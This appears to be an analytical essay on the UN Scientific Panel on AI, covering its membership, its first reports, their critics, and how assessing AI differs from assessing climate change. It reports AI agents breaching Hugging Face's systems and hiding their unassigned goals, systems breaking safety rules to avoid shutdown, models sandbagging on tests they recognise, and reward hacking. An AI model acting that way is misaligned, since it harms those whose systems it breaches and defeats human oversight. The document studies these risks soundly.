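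Guterres sent his list to the Assembly on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly voted on it on 12 February at the request of the United States. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports a result of 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Seventy-two of the 193 member states did not vote. In its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), the G77 supported the list and regretted the call for a vote.

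The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026), she wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

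This is wrong as a description of the Panel, which can neither regulate anything nor tell governments what to do. It is more reasonable as a worry about what might follow, since the Assembly created the Panel together with a forum on governance. But the United States had let the founding resolution pass without a vote six months earlier. It was willing to oppose a resolution alone, since that same morning it had demanded a vote on a different one and cast the only vote against it. It is unclear why its position on the Panel hardened.

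Ukraine supported the Panel but was concerned about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. The only Russian on the list, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which is majority state-owned. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, a government with doubts about one candidate had to accept all 40 or abstain.

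On the same occasion, the United Kingdom said that people would use the Panel's reports only if they trusted its independence and rigour. China wanted the Panel to treat help for countries that lack AI expertise as a "core issue".

### Who the members are

The UN's *Panel Members* lists 19 women and 21 men of 37 nationalities. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most the resolution allows. The breakdown below sorts the members by the regional groups that the UN uses for elections, which place Australia, Canada, Israel, Türkiye and the United States with Western Europe.

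| Regional group | Members | Equal share of 40 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 8 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 10 | 8 |
| Africa | 8 | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 8 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 8 |

The zero draft would have required the panel's 40 members to be drawn equally from each region. Even without that rule, Africa has exactly an equal share, while Latin America and the Caribbean have half that. Asia has far fewer members than its share of the world's population would give it.

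The members' workplaces are also less widely spread than their nationalities suggest. The Senegalese member teaches at Princeton, the Egyptian at ETH Zurich, the Nigerian at Dalhousie University in Canada, the Iranian at Carnegie Mellon and the member from Saint Kitts and Nevis in St Louis. Eight members have affiliations with American universities, but only two of them are on the Panel as Americans. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two members, the most the cap on affiliations allows. Someone who grew up in Dakar may well know things about AI in Senegal that her colleagues at Princeton don't, but a researcher who works in Dakar deals with its electricity supply, university budgets and ministries every week. The Panel has fewer people in that position than the table suggests.

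Roughly three-quarters of the members are computer scientists or AI engineers, judging by the UN's short biographies. The rest include a philosopher, two physicists, a physician, an expert on children's rights online and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021 and co-chairs the Panel with Bengio. Leslie Teo of Singapore was chief economist of an investment fund but now leads work on a language model. The UN describes no member as a labour market specialist, although the Panel has a working group on the economy that covers jobs. Members can consult outside experts, but they still have to judge whom to ask and how far to trust the answers.

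Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. His count matches the list if Salesforce, which sells business software, qualifies as one.

| Member | Nationality | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopian | Microsoft |
| Joëlle Barral | French | Google DeepMind |
| Maximilian Nickel | German | Meta |
| Silvio Savarese | Italian | Salesforce (also a Stanford professor) |

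None of the four is American, so the limit on nationality does not restrict how many members come from American companies. The limit on affiliation applies to each company separately, so in principle ten companies could have supplied two members each. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

Other members besides these four have commercial interests. Neznamov is at Sberbank, Román Orús is a co-founder and the chief scientist of the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing, and Awa Bousso Dramé runs a company called CoastGIS. Jian Wang, who now directs a research laboratory in China, founded Alibaba's cloud computing arm, and several professors have started firms of their own. The seven members whose main job is in business are a minority, and a panel without any would know less about how companies build and sell AI. Whether their presence is a problem depends on how the Panel handles their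 interests, and the resolution's only provision on that is disclosure.

### A panel that writes its own rules

Oweke's main argument is that the Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must both make its rules and apply them, with no guidance from governments and, for the most part, little experience of the UN. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel, so they settled for a vague resolution. At the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary sets such rules and an elected bureau applies them, but the UN Panel has no plenary of governments.

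He sees this as both an opportunity and a risk, because the Panel can choose its own methods and the form of its reports. But he thinks governments will accept the results only if the Panel is open about how it makes its rules, and scientists will respect them only if it has rigorous methods for selecting evidence and reviewing drafts.

Guterres told the members at their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, that they would set their own working methods. The whole Panel seems to have shared this task, judging by Bengio's account, and the resolution does not reserve it for the co-chairs and vice-chairs. A plenary does not guarantee good rules either, since the IPCC had one from the start and still went more than twenty years without a conflict of interest policy.

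A plenary is a body outside the group of authors that can insist on rules and ask whether the authors followed them. The General Assembly can question the Panel's co-chairs up to twice a year but has no formal power over the Panel's procedures, short of ending the Panel.

The co-chairs described the Panel's methods to the Assembly in June. The Panel had formed seven working groups, each with a volunteer to keep it on schedule, and all 40 members met online every week. At a meeting in Madrid in April, they added a smaller editorial group, open to any member, to settle urgent questions. They also agreed that nobody should be able to veto what most of the others had accepted. Each member would read the finished text and either sign off or have a disagreement recorded at the end, but no member recorded one.

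This rule resembles the dissenting note that Ireland used in the AI Safety Report's interim edition, except that the dissenters here would be scientists instead of government nominees. It is sensible, and IPCC authors may wish they had one like it. But the members devised it after they had started writing, and the public learned of it from a speech.

At the same session, the EU asked how the Panel managed conflicts of interest, given its members' ties to technology companies, and wanted safeguards to keep those companies out of the Panel's internal discussions. Ressa listed continuing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who could see documents or attend meetings. These measures address leaks to an employer but don't settle when a member should withdraw from a discussion. The United Kingdom asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology, and neither co-chair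 answered directly.

The Panel does not appear to have published any rules of procedure, and its preliminary report of 1 July did not include them. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden found no account of how the Panel decides when its members disagree, and no declarations of individual members' interests. They recommended a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must step aside. They also thought it unclear whether governments could filter the Panel's findings as they do the IPCC's summaries. However, the UN's FAQ rules out any UN review or approval of the findings, and the resolution gives governments no such power.

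The IPCC also keeps its authors' disclosure forms confidential, but it publishes its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders know what test it applies. They can't tell whether the UN Panel allows a member who works for Microsoft or Meta to help draft a passage on the market power of large technology companies. Bengio's account suggests that nothing prevented this, because all 40 members had access to every working group's drafts and meetings.

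## The UN Scientific Panel on AI: its first publications and their critics

The members of the UN Panel wrote their first report while they were still working out how to write reports. They had four months between their first meeting and the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. On 1 July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its *Preliminary Report*. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the launch, co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that the members wrote it "in about a month and a half", a quarter of the time that Yoshua Bengio's team had spent on the interim AI Safety Report.

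### How the members wrote the Preliminary Report

The forty members met once in person, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online. Three people from the United Nations University, the UN's research institution, helped with drafting and editing. They answered to the Panel for content and wording, and to the university only for administration. Nine officials from other UN bodies, including UNESCO and the human rights office, served as rapporteurs, who usually take notes and summarise discussions.

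The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, under the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that this office has its own policy mandate, and they want a firewall between it and the scientists. The Panel says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and its members have promised, as UN "experts on mission", to take no instructions from governments or anyone else. But a secretariat can influence the work without giving orders, and the UN's calendar certainly affects when the Panel publishes. The Panel released its first report five days before the Geneva meeting, and its second publication as world leaders gathered in New York.

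The Panel had no budget of its own and relied on donations. The secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a charity financed by the founder of eBay, and says the Panel could not have done its work without them. No AI company is on the list. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from help in kind. They propose pooling the donations so that no government's gift could pay for a particular publication.

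The Panel mentions no outside review in its account of how it wrote the report. It calls the report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", so that consultation would come after publication. Bengio and colleagues name the outside organisations that reviewed the 2026 AI Safety Report, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the African Centre for Technology Studies.

Outside reviewers would probably have caught some simple mistakes. The Panel supports a sentence about the gains from well-designed AI tools in classrooms with a 2017 paper on a programme that gave children laptops. A cross-reference on AI testing leads to a section on market concentration. The members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where they presumably meant "unanimous". None of these mistakes alters a main finding. However, Gill describes what the report documents as "independently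 verified" in the launch press release (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), and nobody outside the Panel appears to have verified it. The members have more time for their next annual report, which is due at the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Preliminary Report* page).

### What the Panel found and what it could not settle

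The Panel's central finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The Panel also reported that the length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. By November, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

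A few countries and companies control this progress. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, and private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. The benefits are uneven too. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and the screening saved sight because a network of clinics already existed to treat those who needed it. In Tigrinya, a language spoken by seven to nine million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia, software has translated "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides".

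The Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. It also found some laboratory evidence of systems breaking safety rules to avoid being shut down, and it adopted the AI Safety Report's idea of an evidence dilemma.

The Panel acknowledged that it does not know whether time saved on individual tasks will speed up economic growth, or what will happen to jobs. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The Panel also could not say how far AI raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic, or how much AI harms the environment over its whole life cycle. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, such as laws, technical standards and voluntary codes, but found little evidence of whether they work.

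### "Broad consensus"

According to a disclaimer at the front of the report, the text is "a broad consensus" and no member need endorse every point. At the launch, Ressa instead described the report as the minimum that all forty scientists accepted. She said that forty scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", so the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". It can't be a minimum that everyone accepts if members may reject individual points. Readers can't tell whether forty members or twenty-five agree that the gap between AI's abilities and the management of its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

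Tucker and colleagues call this smoothing. The Panel describes its mandate as documenting scientific disagreement as well as consensus, and Tucker and colleagues want it to set out competing views with the grounds for each. The Panel does report where studies conflict, as it did on jobs, and Bengio told reporters that its members had stressed how uncertain the technology's future is. The members recorded no dissents, but they had only a few weeks to write and a strong interest in showing that scientists from rival countries could agree, so the lack of dissents is weak evidence that they had no serious differences.

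Tucker and colleagues compare the Panel with older bodies on the disclosure of members' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, whereas the IPCC keeps its forms confidential. They recommend a searchable database for the Panel, though they say they have no evidence of capture. Publishing the forms might put off some company scientists, but forty forms are far easier to publish than the many hundreds an IPCC cycle produces. Tucker and colleagues disclose their own interests too, noting that Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and their editor adds that the magazine has taken grants from the Omidyar Network.

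### Developers' evidence and the choice of priorities

The Panel warns that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, so that assurance "largely depends on developer goodwill". Tucker and colleagues reply that the Panel's own claims about AI's abilities rest heavily on evidence from developers or groups close to them, and that it never explains how it corrects for this. Some of that evidence is more independent than they acknowledge. Epoch AI, a research institute, compiled the test scores, and METR produced the estimate of task lengths.

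Their point about correction is stronger. On the page after its chart of rising scores, the Panel lists reasons to distrust such scores. A model may look better than it is because it memorised the answers during training, or worse because it recognised the test and deliberately did badly. The Panel does not estimate how much either problem affects the scores in the chart. It also does not mark sources from industry, whereas the AI Safety Report marks them with asterisks.

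Tucker and colleagues also ask why the Panel gives so much space to the most advanced models and catastrophic risk, and so little to the everyday harms of existing systems. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity but want to know how the Panel ranked its topics.

The report is broader than that criticism suggests. Two of its seven chapters of findings by domain cover human rights, culture and children, and it discusses flattering chatbots and fake sexual images at some length. Press coverage was narrower. The Straits Times ran Reuters' story under the headline *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, which fairly reflected Bengio's words in the press release. The report named the environment, child safety and governance instruments as possible subjects for thematic briefs,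 and Ressa told reporters that members had discussed a brief on children. The first brief was instead about losing control of AI, the risk with which Bengio is most closely associated. A serious incident that summer is probably the main reason, but the Panel has not published a method for choosing subjects.

### Who acts in the report's sentences

Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, thinks the Panel's language hides the people responsible for AI. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares the Panel's definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD described systems that work towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also left out "human-defined", but still described systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The Panel describes systems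 that "perceive, learn and act" and learn "from experience represented by data", without mentioning objectives or designers.

Salvaggio finds the same habit in the rest of the text. The Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the tendency to flatter users. Salvaggio answers that developers strengthened the tendency in training and executives then released the product. The difference matters to a regulator because only his version identifies whose decisions to investigate. He would like the Panel to follow the IPCC, which has said for years that human activity is warming the planet. In support, he quotes the Panel's own statement that the main drivers of harm are "design and deployment decisions".

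Salvaggio overstates his case when he writes that the living people responsible are effectively absent. The Panel does say that private firms decide what data to train on, what safeguards to use and when to release a model. Bengio said at the launch that the technology is "not some God-given thing" and that people develop it under rules they can change. Salvaggio also suggests that warnings of extinction work as free advertising for AI companies, but the warnings could do that and still be true. He is right about the definition, though, and officials are most likely to copy that part of a report into law.

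### The first thematic brief

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its internal tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) dates the disclosure to 21 July. The Panel published its brief two months later, on 21 September.

A passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* distinguishes two kinds of AI failure. Some failures come from incompetence, and better models make fewer of them. Others come from misalignment, where a system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with what its user wants, and a better model can do more damage. For example, software that misreads train timetables will improve as it gets more capable, but software that was rewarded in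 training for *appearing* to finish its work may get better at hiding what it left undone. The Panel places the OpenAI incident in the second group, because the agents pursued a goal that nobody had assigned and tried to conceal it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. According to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Panel's web page introducing the brief, the members did not estimate how likely a severe case is or when one might happen. They concluded that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, and reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle failures.

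Two months is very fast for an international assessment, but it was too slow to inform the first political reactions. Members of the US Congress had introduced two bills on advanced AI on 23 July. One, whose sponsors Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the incident, would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. The brief may be more useful to governments without their own AI experts, which otherwise had to rely on the companies and the press.

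The Panel released the text as an "advance unedited version", the UN's label for documents its editors have not finished. The Panel will post updates at the same web address and list the earlier versions there. Updating the text is sensible because the subject is changing, but newspapers covered the first version and few readers will come back for later ones. Neither the web page nor the press release mentions outside reviewers.

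The Panel drew on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research. Two months after the event, hardly any literature on it existed. OpenAI's account was also changing. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which has separate entries for July, August and September, explains that OpenAI first saw the matter mainly as a security problem and later as one of misalignment. METR's investigation gave the Panel some check on OpenAI's account. But the Panel has no right to any company's records, whereas air accident investigators can take possession of a flight recorder.

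### Precaution without recommendations

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, states that the members do not predict a severe loss of control, but do not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. The precautionary principle rests on the same reasoning, but the statement is only about evidence and does not recommend any action. Similarly, a doctor who tells a patient with a clear scan that such scans miss a third of tumours leaves the patient to decide whether to have another. If she added that the risk was too high to ignore, she would be making a recommendation, because that judgement depends on how much risk the patient will accept.

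Parts of the press release go that far. The Panel declares in it that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and one member, Qinghua Lu, says that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The Panel describes the brief as reviewing options "rather than issuing recommendations", but journalists understandably reported a recommendation. Global Issues ran a story by the UN's own news service under the title *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Hindustan Times wrote in *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* that the UN "has called for a comprehensive review of the technology". Hindustan Times and Common Dreams both reproduced a sentence of Lu's that the press release had printed twice by mistake, so reporters were evidently working from the release.

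The *Preliminary Report* also lapses into advice when it calls a UN platform for talks between governments, scientists and developers "one promising option". Ressa gave advice at the launch too, saying that the "most urgent governance shift" was from policing individual pieces of content to regulating the systems that spread them.

At the launch, an AFP reporter asked whether the ban on recommendations was a mistake, since the IPCC had spent decades describing climate change without getting governments to act. Bengio answered that facts and preferences are different things and that "the truth gets distorted" when they mix, as in the wrangling over the IPCC's summary. He said people with experience of that process had advised the Panel to leave policy to the Global Dialogue, and that members could still campaign in their own names. His division works better for a question such as how often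 agents break rules in tests than for the word "urgent", which combines a forecast with a judgement about what people should fear.

### Misalignment or corporate misconduct?

Three of the July critics responded to the brief in October. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the agents did what their makers had set them up to do. If a company gives software a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces its rules weakly, they write, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. They object that the Panel turned a familiar failure of security and oversight into a technical mystery about the model.

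The Panel's press release acknowledges the company's failings, giving neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but it calls the training of agents the "more insidious and grave concern". The two explanations are compatible, just as a bridge can collapse both because its steel cracked and because someone skipped an inspection. A panel made up mostly of computer scientists will naturally spend more time on the technical cause.

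Tucker and colleagues also think the Panel gave too little weight to legal liability. The brief describes liability as one way to make those responsible bear the costs, but notes the difficulty of proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm. The critics reply that corporate misconduct is reason enough to act, without relying on contested predictions of catastrophe. The Panel could not have recommended such action, but it could have assessed how liability has changed companies' behaviour in other dangerous industries, where there are decades of evidence.

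The dispute over wording also continued. The brief includes a note that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices". The note seems to be a reply to Salvaggio, though the Panel has not said so. Tucker and colleagues found that the members did not follow their own note, writing that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward and were capable of "recognising a safety conflict". A record of behaviour indeed cannot show that an agent acted "willingly". But the critics overstate their case when they say it is well known that such systems categorically lack intentions, because philosophers and AI researchers still dispute this. The Panel could report what the agents did and wrote without taking a position on their motives.

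On the day the brief came out, several members spoke against alarm. AFP's report, published in The Straits Times as *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, quotes Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the Panel, saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Barral had been asked about a former Anthropic employee who said that AI developers believed their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ressa complained that people talk about AI risk as if it were either the end of the world or nothing, but in July she had said in the Panel's press release that the risks to "our species" were too high.

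Barral's employer has an obvious interest in keeping people calm about AI, but Bengio, who has warned about extreme risks for years, made a similar point. He wanted people to distinguish what scientists know about the risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree. The *Preliminary Report* often uses "may" for both. Tucker and colleagues had already proposed in July attaching calibrated confidence levels to the findings, as the IPCC does.

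## How AI differs from climate change as a subject of assessment

Confidence levels work for the IPCC partly because its authors can base them on decades of published research. Climate scientists share long temperature records, run their models at public laboratories and debate their findings in journals. Governments began asking for international assessments of general-purpose AI only in 2023. The evidence for these assessments is newer, and the companies being assessed hold much of it. But climate science has faced several of the same difficulties, some in its early years and some today.

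### The pace of change

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had reported a doubling time of four to seven months. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs an AI model on the same tasks, and estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

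If the best models' horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t/d*) over *t* months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold in a year. In the three months it takes to draft a chapter, it would grow to about 1.8 times its starting length.

| Interval | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months, to draft a chapter | 1.8-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
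| Six months, about the gap between the literature cutoff and publication of the IPCC's 2021 physical science report | 3.2-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| One year, between annual reports | 10-fold | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Four years, about the time that IPCC report took | 10,000-fold | 4,100-fold | 120-fold |

The bottom row shows why the calculation should not be read as a forecast. The best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026, and ten thousand times that is more than a century of one person's work. The trend may continue for another year, but the calculation can't establish that. It also relies on a single, uncertain measure. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the top of that range is more than a year of progress ahead of the bottom.

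AI agents seem to do worse on ordinary work than on tests. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The rate varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. On METR's tests, the best models succeed about as often on tasks roughly ten times as long. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. By his calculation, the lengths extrapolated from test scores are 33 and 41 times greater, and he thinks the gap is widening.

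Part of that gap arises because METR times people with general skills, and a specialist who knows the code may finish the same job up to ten times faster. Naam allows for this and still finds a large discrepancy. But OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, so a report on AI at work would also be out of date within a year.

Some of what the IPCC assesses also changes quickly. The atmosphere warms by about 0.2°C per decade, but the unit cost of solar power fell by 85% between 2010 and 2019, according to the IPCC's 2022 report. That is a halving about every 3.3 years, fast enough to make cost estimates in one assessment look badly wrong by the next. METR's measure has been doubling about eleven times as fast as solar costs halved. Comparing a price with a test result is crude, but it suggests that AI assessors face a much more severe version of this problem.

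### Evidence that companies hold

Outsiders know how often OpenAI's agents succeed because OpenAI chose to publish the figures. OpenAI has also called for a rule requiring AI companies to track and report how much AI is speeding up their research. Companies don't have to report most of what assessors would want to know. The UN Panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that AI has nothing like the independent testing of medicines and aircraft.

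METR's investigation of Anthropic shows what can happen even when a company cooperates. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there in 2026, with access to internal test scores, data on training and interviews with staff. They concluded that by October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript from a careers charity that worries about AI risk, METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.)

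Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the conclusions, as saying that the missing evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors. That reason is believable, but it means an assessment panel could cite the finding without being able to check it. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. METR also needs Anthropic's permission to return, whereas bank examiners do not need a bank's permission.

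Climate scientists have also had trouble with company secrets. From the late 1970s, scientists at the oil company Exxon modelled global warming while the company publicly cast doubt on such models. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes judged that 63% to 83% of the company scientists' projections had been accurate. Exxon also belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, the lobby group that attacked Benjamin Santer over the IPCC's 1995 report.

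Exxon's secrecy probably delayed action on climate change, but it could not keep the science from the IPCC, because university and government scientists had the same physics, built similar models and reached similar answers. Outsiders cannot easily repeat an AI company's work, because they would need the model itself. For example, one promising method for detecting dishonest output trains a simple program on a model's internal signals, so nobody can try it on a closed model without access to those signals. The ozone treaty's technology panel is a closer precedent than the IPCC here, because it also needed knowledge that only companies had, but the law had already given those companies a reason to share it.

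### Preprints, and more papers than anyone can read

Published AI research often appears first as preprints. In October 2026 the preprint server arXiv announced that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", and it limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap response to AI. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October. These figures include physics, mathematics and other fields, so they show how much faster papers now arrive overall but not how many an AI panel must read.

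AI researchers also have peer review, mostly through conferences. NeurIPS, the best known, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025 (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*). Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, thinks the field's weakness is combining results. AI researchers win much more prestige for new findings than for reviews of existing ones. Public health researchers use a formal scale to grade evidence before it shapes policy. The International AI Safety Report instead relies on its writers' judgement of a source's originality, its impact and how openly it describes its methods and limitations.

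A panel on AI has to do more to sift out unreliable evidence than the IPCC's authors, who can start from journal articles and published reviews. Review can still miss errors, as the IPCC's did with a mistaken claim about Himalayan glaciers.

The number of papers is a problem for the IPCC too. Al Khourdajie (2025) reports in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* that the IPCC's first assessment cited a number of studies equal to 60% of the climate studies in a large index of journals. By the sixth assessment, this had fallen to about 15%. IPCC authors may have become more selective, as he acknowledges, and a sound conclusion doesn't require reading every paper. But the IPCC's principles require its assessments to be comprehensive, and a team that sees a small share of the literature can miss a finding without knowing it. The reports have also grown.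 Two of the main reports in the sixth assessment exceeded 2,000 pages and another exceeded 3,000.

Some climate researchers already use AI to find relevant papers in a large literature. In one method, experts read a sample of abstracts and mark which are relevant. A program learns from their labels and ranks the remaining papers. The experts read the highest-ranked ones, correct the program's mistakes and run it again. William Lamb and colleagues combined a method of this kind with a database of place names to sort about 4,000 studies of climate action in cities, and found regions that researchers had neglected.

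Such tools are much better at finding papers than at judging them. Al Khourdajie writes that they can't yet appraise the quality of a study or weigh conflicting results in context, and the IPCC's confidence levels record those judgments. Language models also sometimes misreport the sources they cite. He says the IPCC could produce its own AI-assisted maps of the literature or assess those that other researchers publish. Even if it does only the latter, its authors will need to know how to check them.

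Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026), in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, worry that automation could weaken the IPCC's authority. They think much of an assessment's value comes from hundreds of researchers debating until they reach a shared understanding, and from governments then accepting it. A program that wrote a good summary by itself would skip both steps. They also imagine political groups using AI to produce rival "shadow" assessments from the same papers. An official IPCC chatbot might limit the confusion, but it could give slightly different answers to two officials who asked about melting permafrost.

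A ban would have drawbacks too. In one survey that Buck and colleagues cite, non-native English speakers needed 91% more time to read a paper in English, so authors from poorer countries could gain the most from translation and writing tools. Any general policy would need the consensus of the same governments that have failed six times to agree on a timetable. An AI panel would face a further problem if its members used a commercial chatbot to sift the evidence, because they would be relying on a company whose products they assess.

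### Measurement without a thermometer

The global temperature record goes back to 1850, and a degree measured then is the same as a degree measured now. Tests of AI, by contrast, become less useful as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95% in 2026. Once every leading model scores near the top, the test can no longer show which is better or whether progress has slowed. Researchers then write a harder test, whose scores are not comparable with the old ones.

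METR has tried to build a lasting scale by using task length as its unit, but its estimates also change when the tasks do. In January, METR (2026) published results from a revised set of tasks. Its estimates for two older versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for the newer GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and had to estimate the rest.

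Nathan Witkin concludes in *Against the METR graph* that METR's measure reveals almost nothing of substance about AI's larger effects. He objects that METR recruited too few people to measure how long the tasks take humans, and drew them mainly from its own peers. He also points out that a computer can score every task automatically, that none involves working with others, and that few penalize mistakes. These are good reasons to distrust the exact figures but weaker reasons to dismiss the trend, because a test that overstates every model's ability by the same factor would still show how fast models improve. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and so can train models on them most easily. The acceleration may be smaller in work that is hard to check.

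Climate scientists have also argued about instruments. In the 1990s, a satellite record seemed to show that the lower atmosphere was hardly warming, and sceptics relied on it for years. Researchers eventually traced much of the discrepancy to the satellites' drifting orbits. They could settle the dispute because they had several independent records of the same physical quantity, including weather balloons and thermometers on the ground.

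The difference in measurement between AI and climate change is smaller for their effects on people. No instrument measures how much harm a drought does to a village, and when the IPCC tried to put a money value on lives in 1995, governments disowned the chapter. AI's effects on jobs, schools and elections are similarly hard to measure. Comparing AI only with temperature, the IPCC's easiest case, therefore overstates the difference.

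An AI model that recognises a test may hide a dangerous ability, and repeating the test would not reveal it. Temperature measurements do not have this problem, because the air is the same temperature whether or not anybody measures it.

Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and cut exhaust pollution until the test was over. Researchers in West Virginia noticed the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI is to monitor how models behave after release. The UN Panel recognises the value of this but notes that developers have no common way to share usage records without compromising users' privacy, and that nobody can monitor a model that people have downloaded to their own machines.

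### How far the experts disagree

Surveys of AI researchers show deep disagreement about where the technology is going. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AI that matches people's general ability. Leading companies were then spending tens of billions of dollars on that approach, so many researchers either thought the companies were wrong or had a stricter idea of what counts as general ability.

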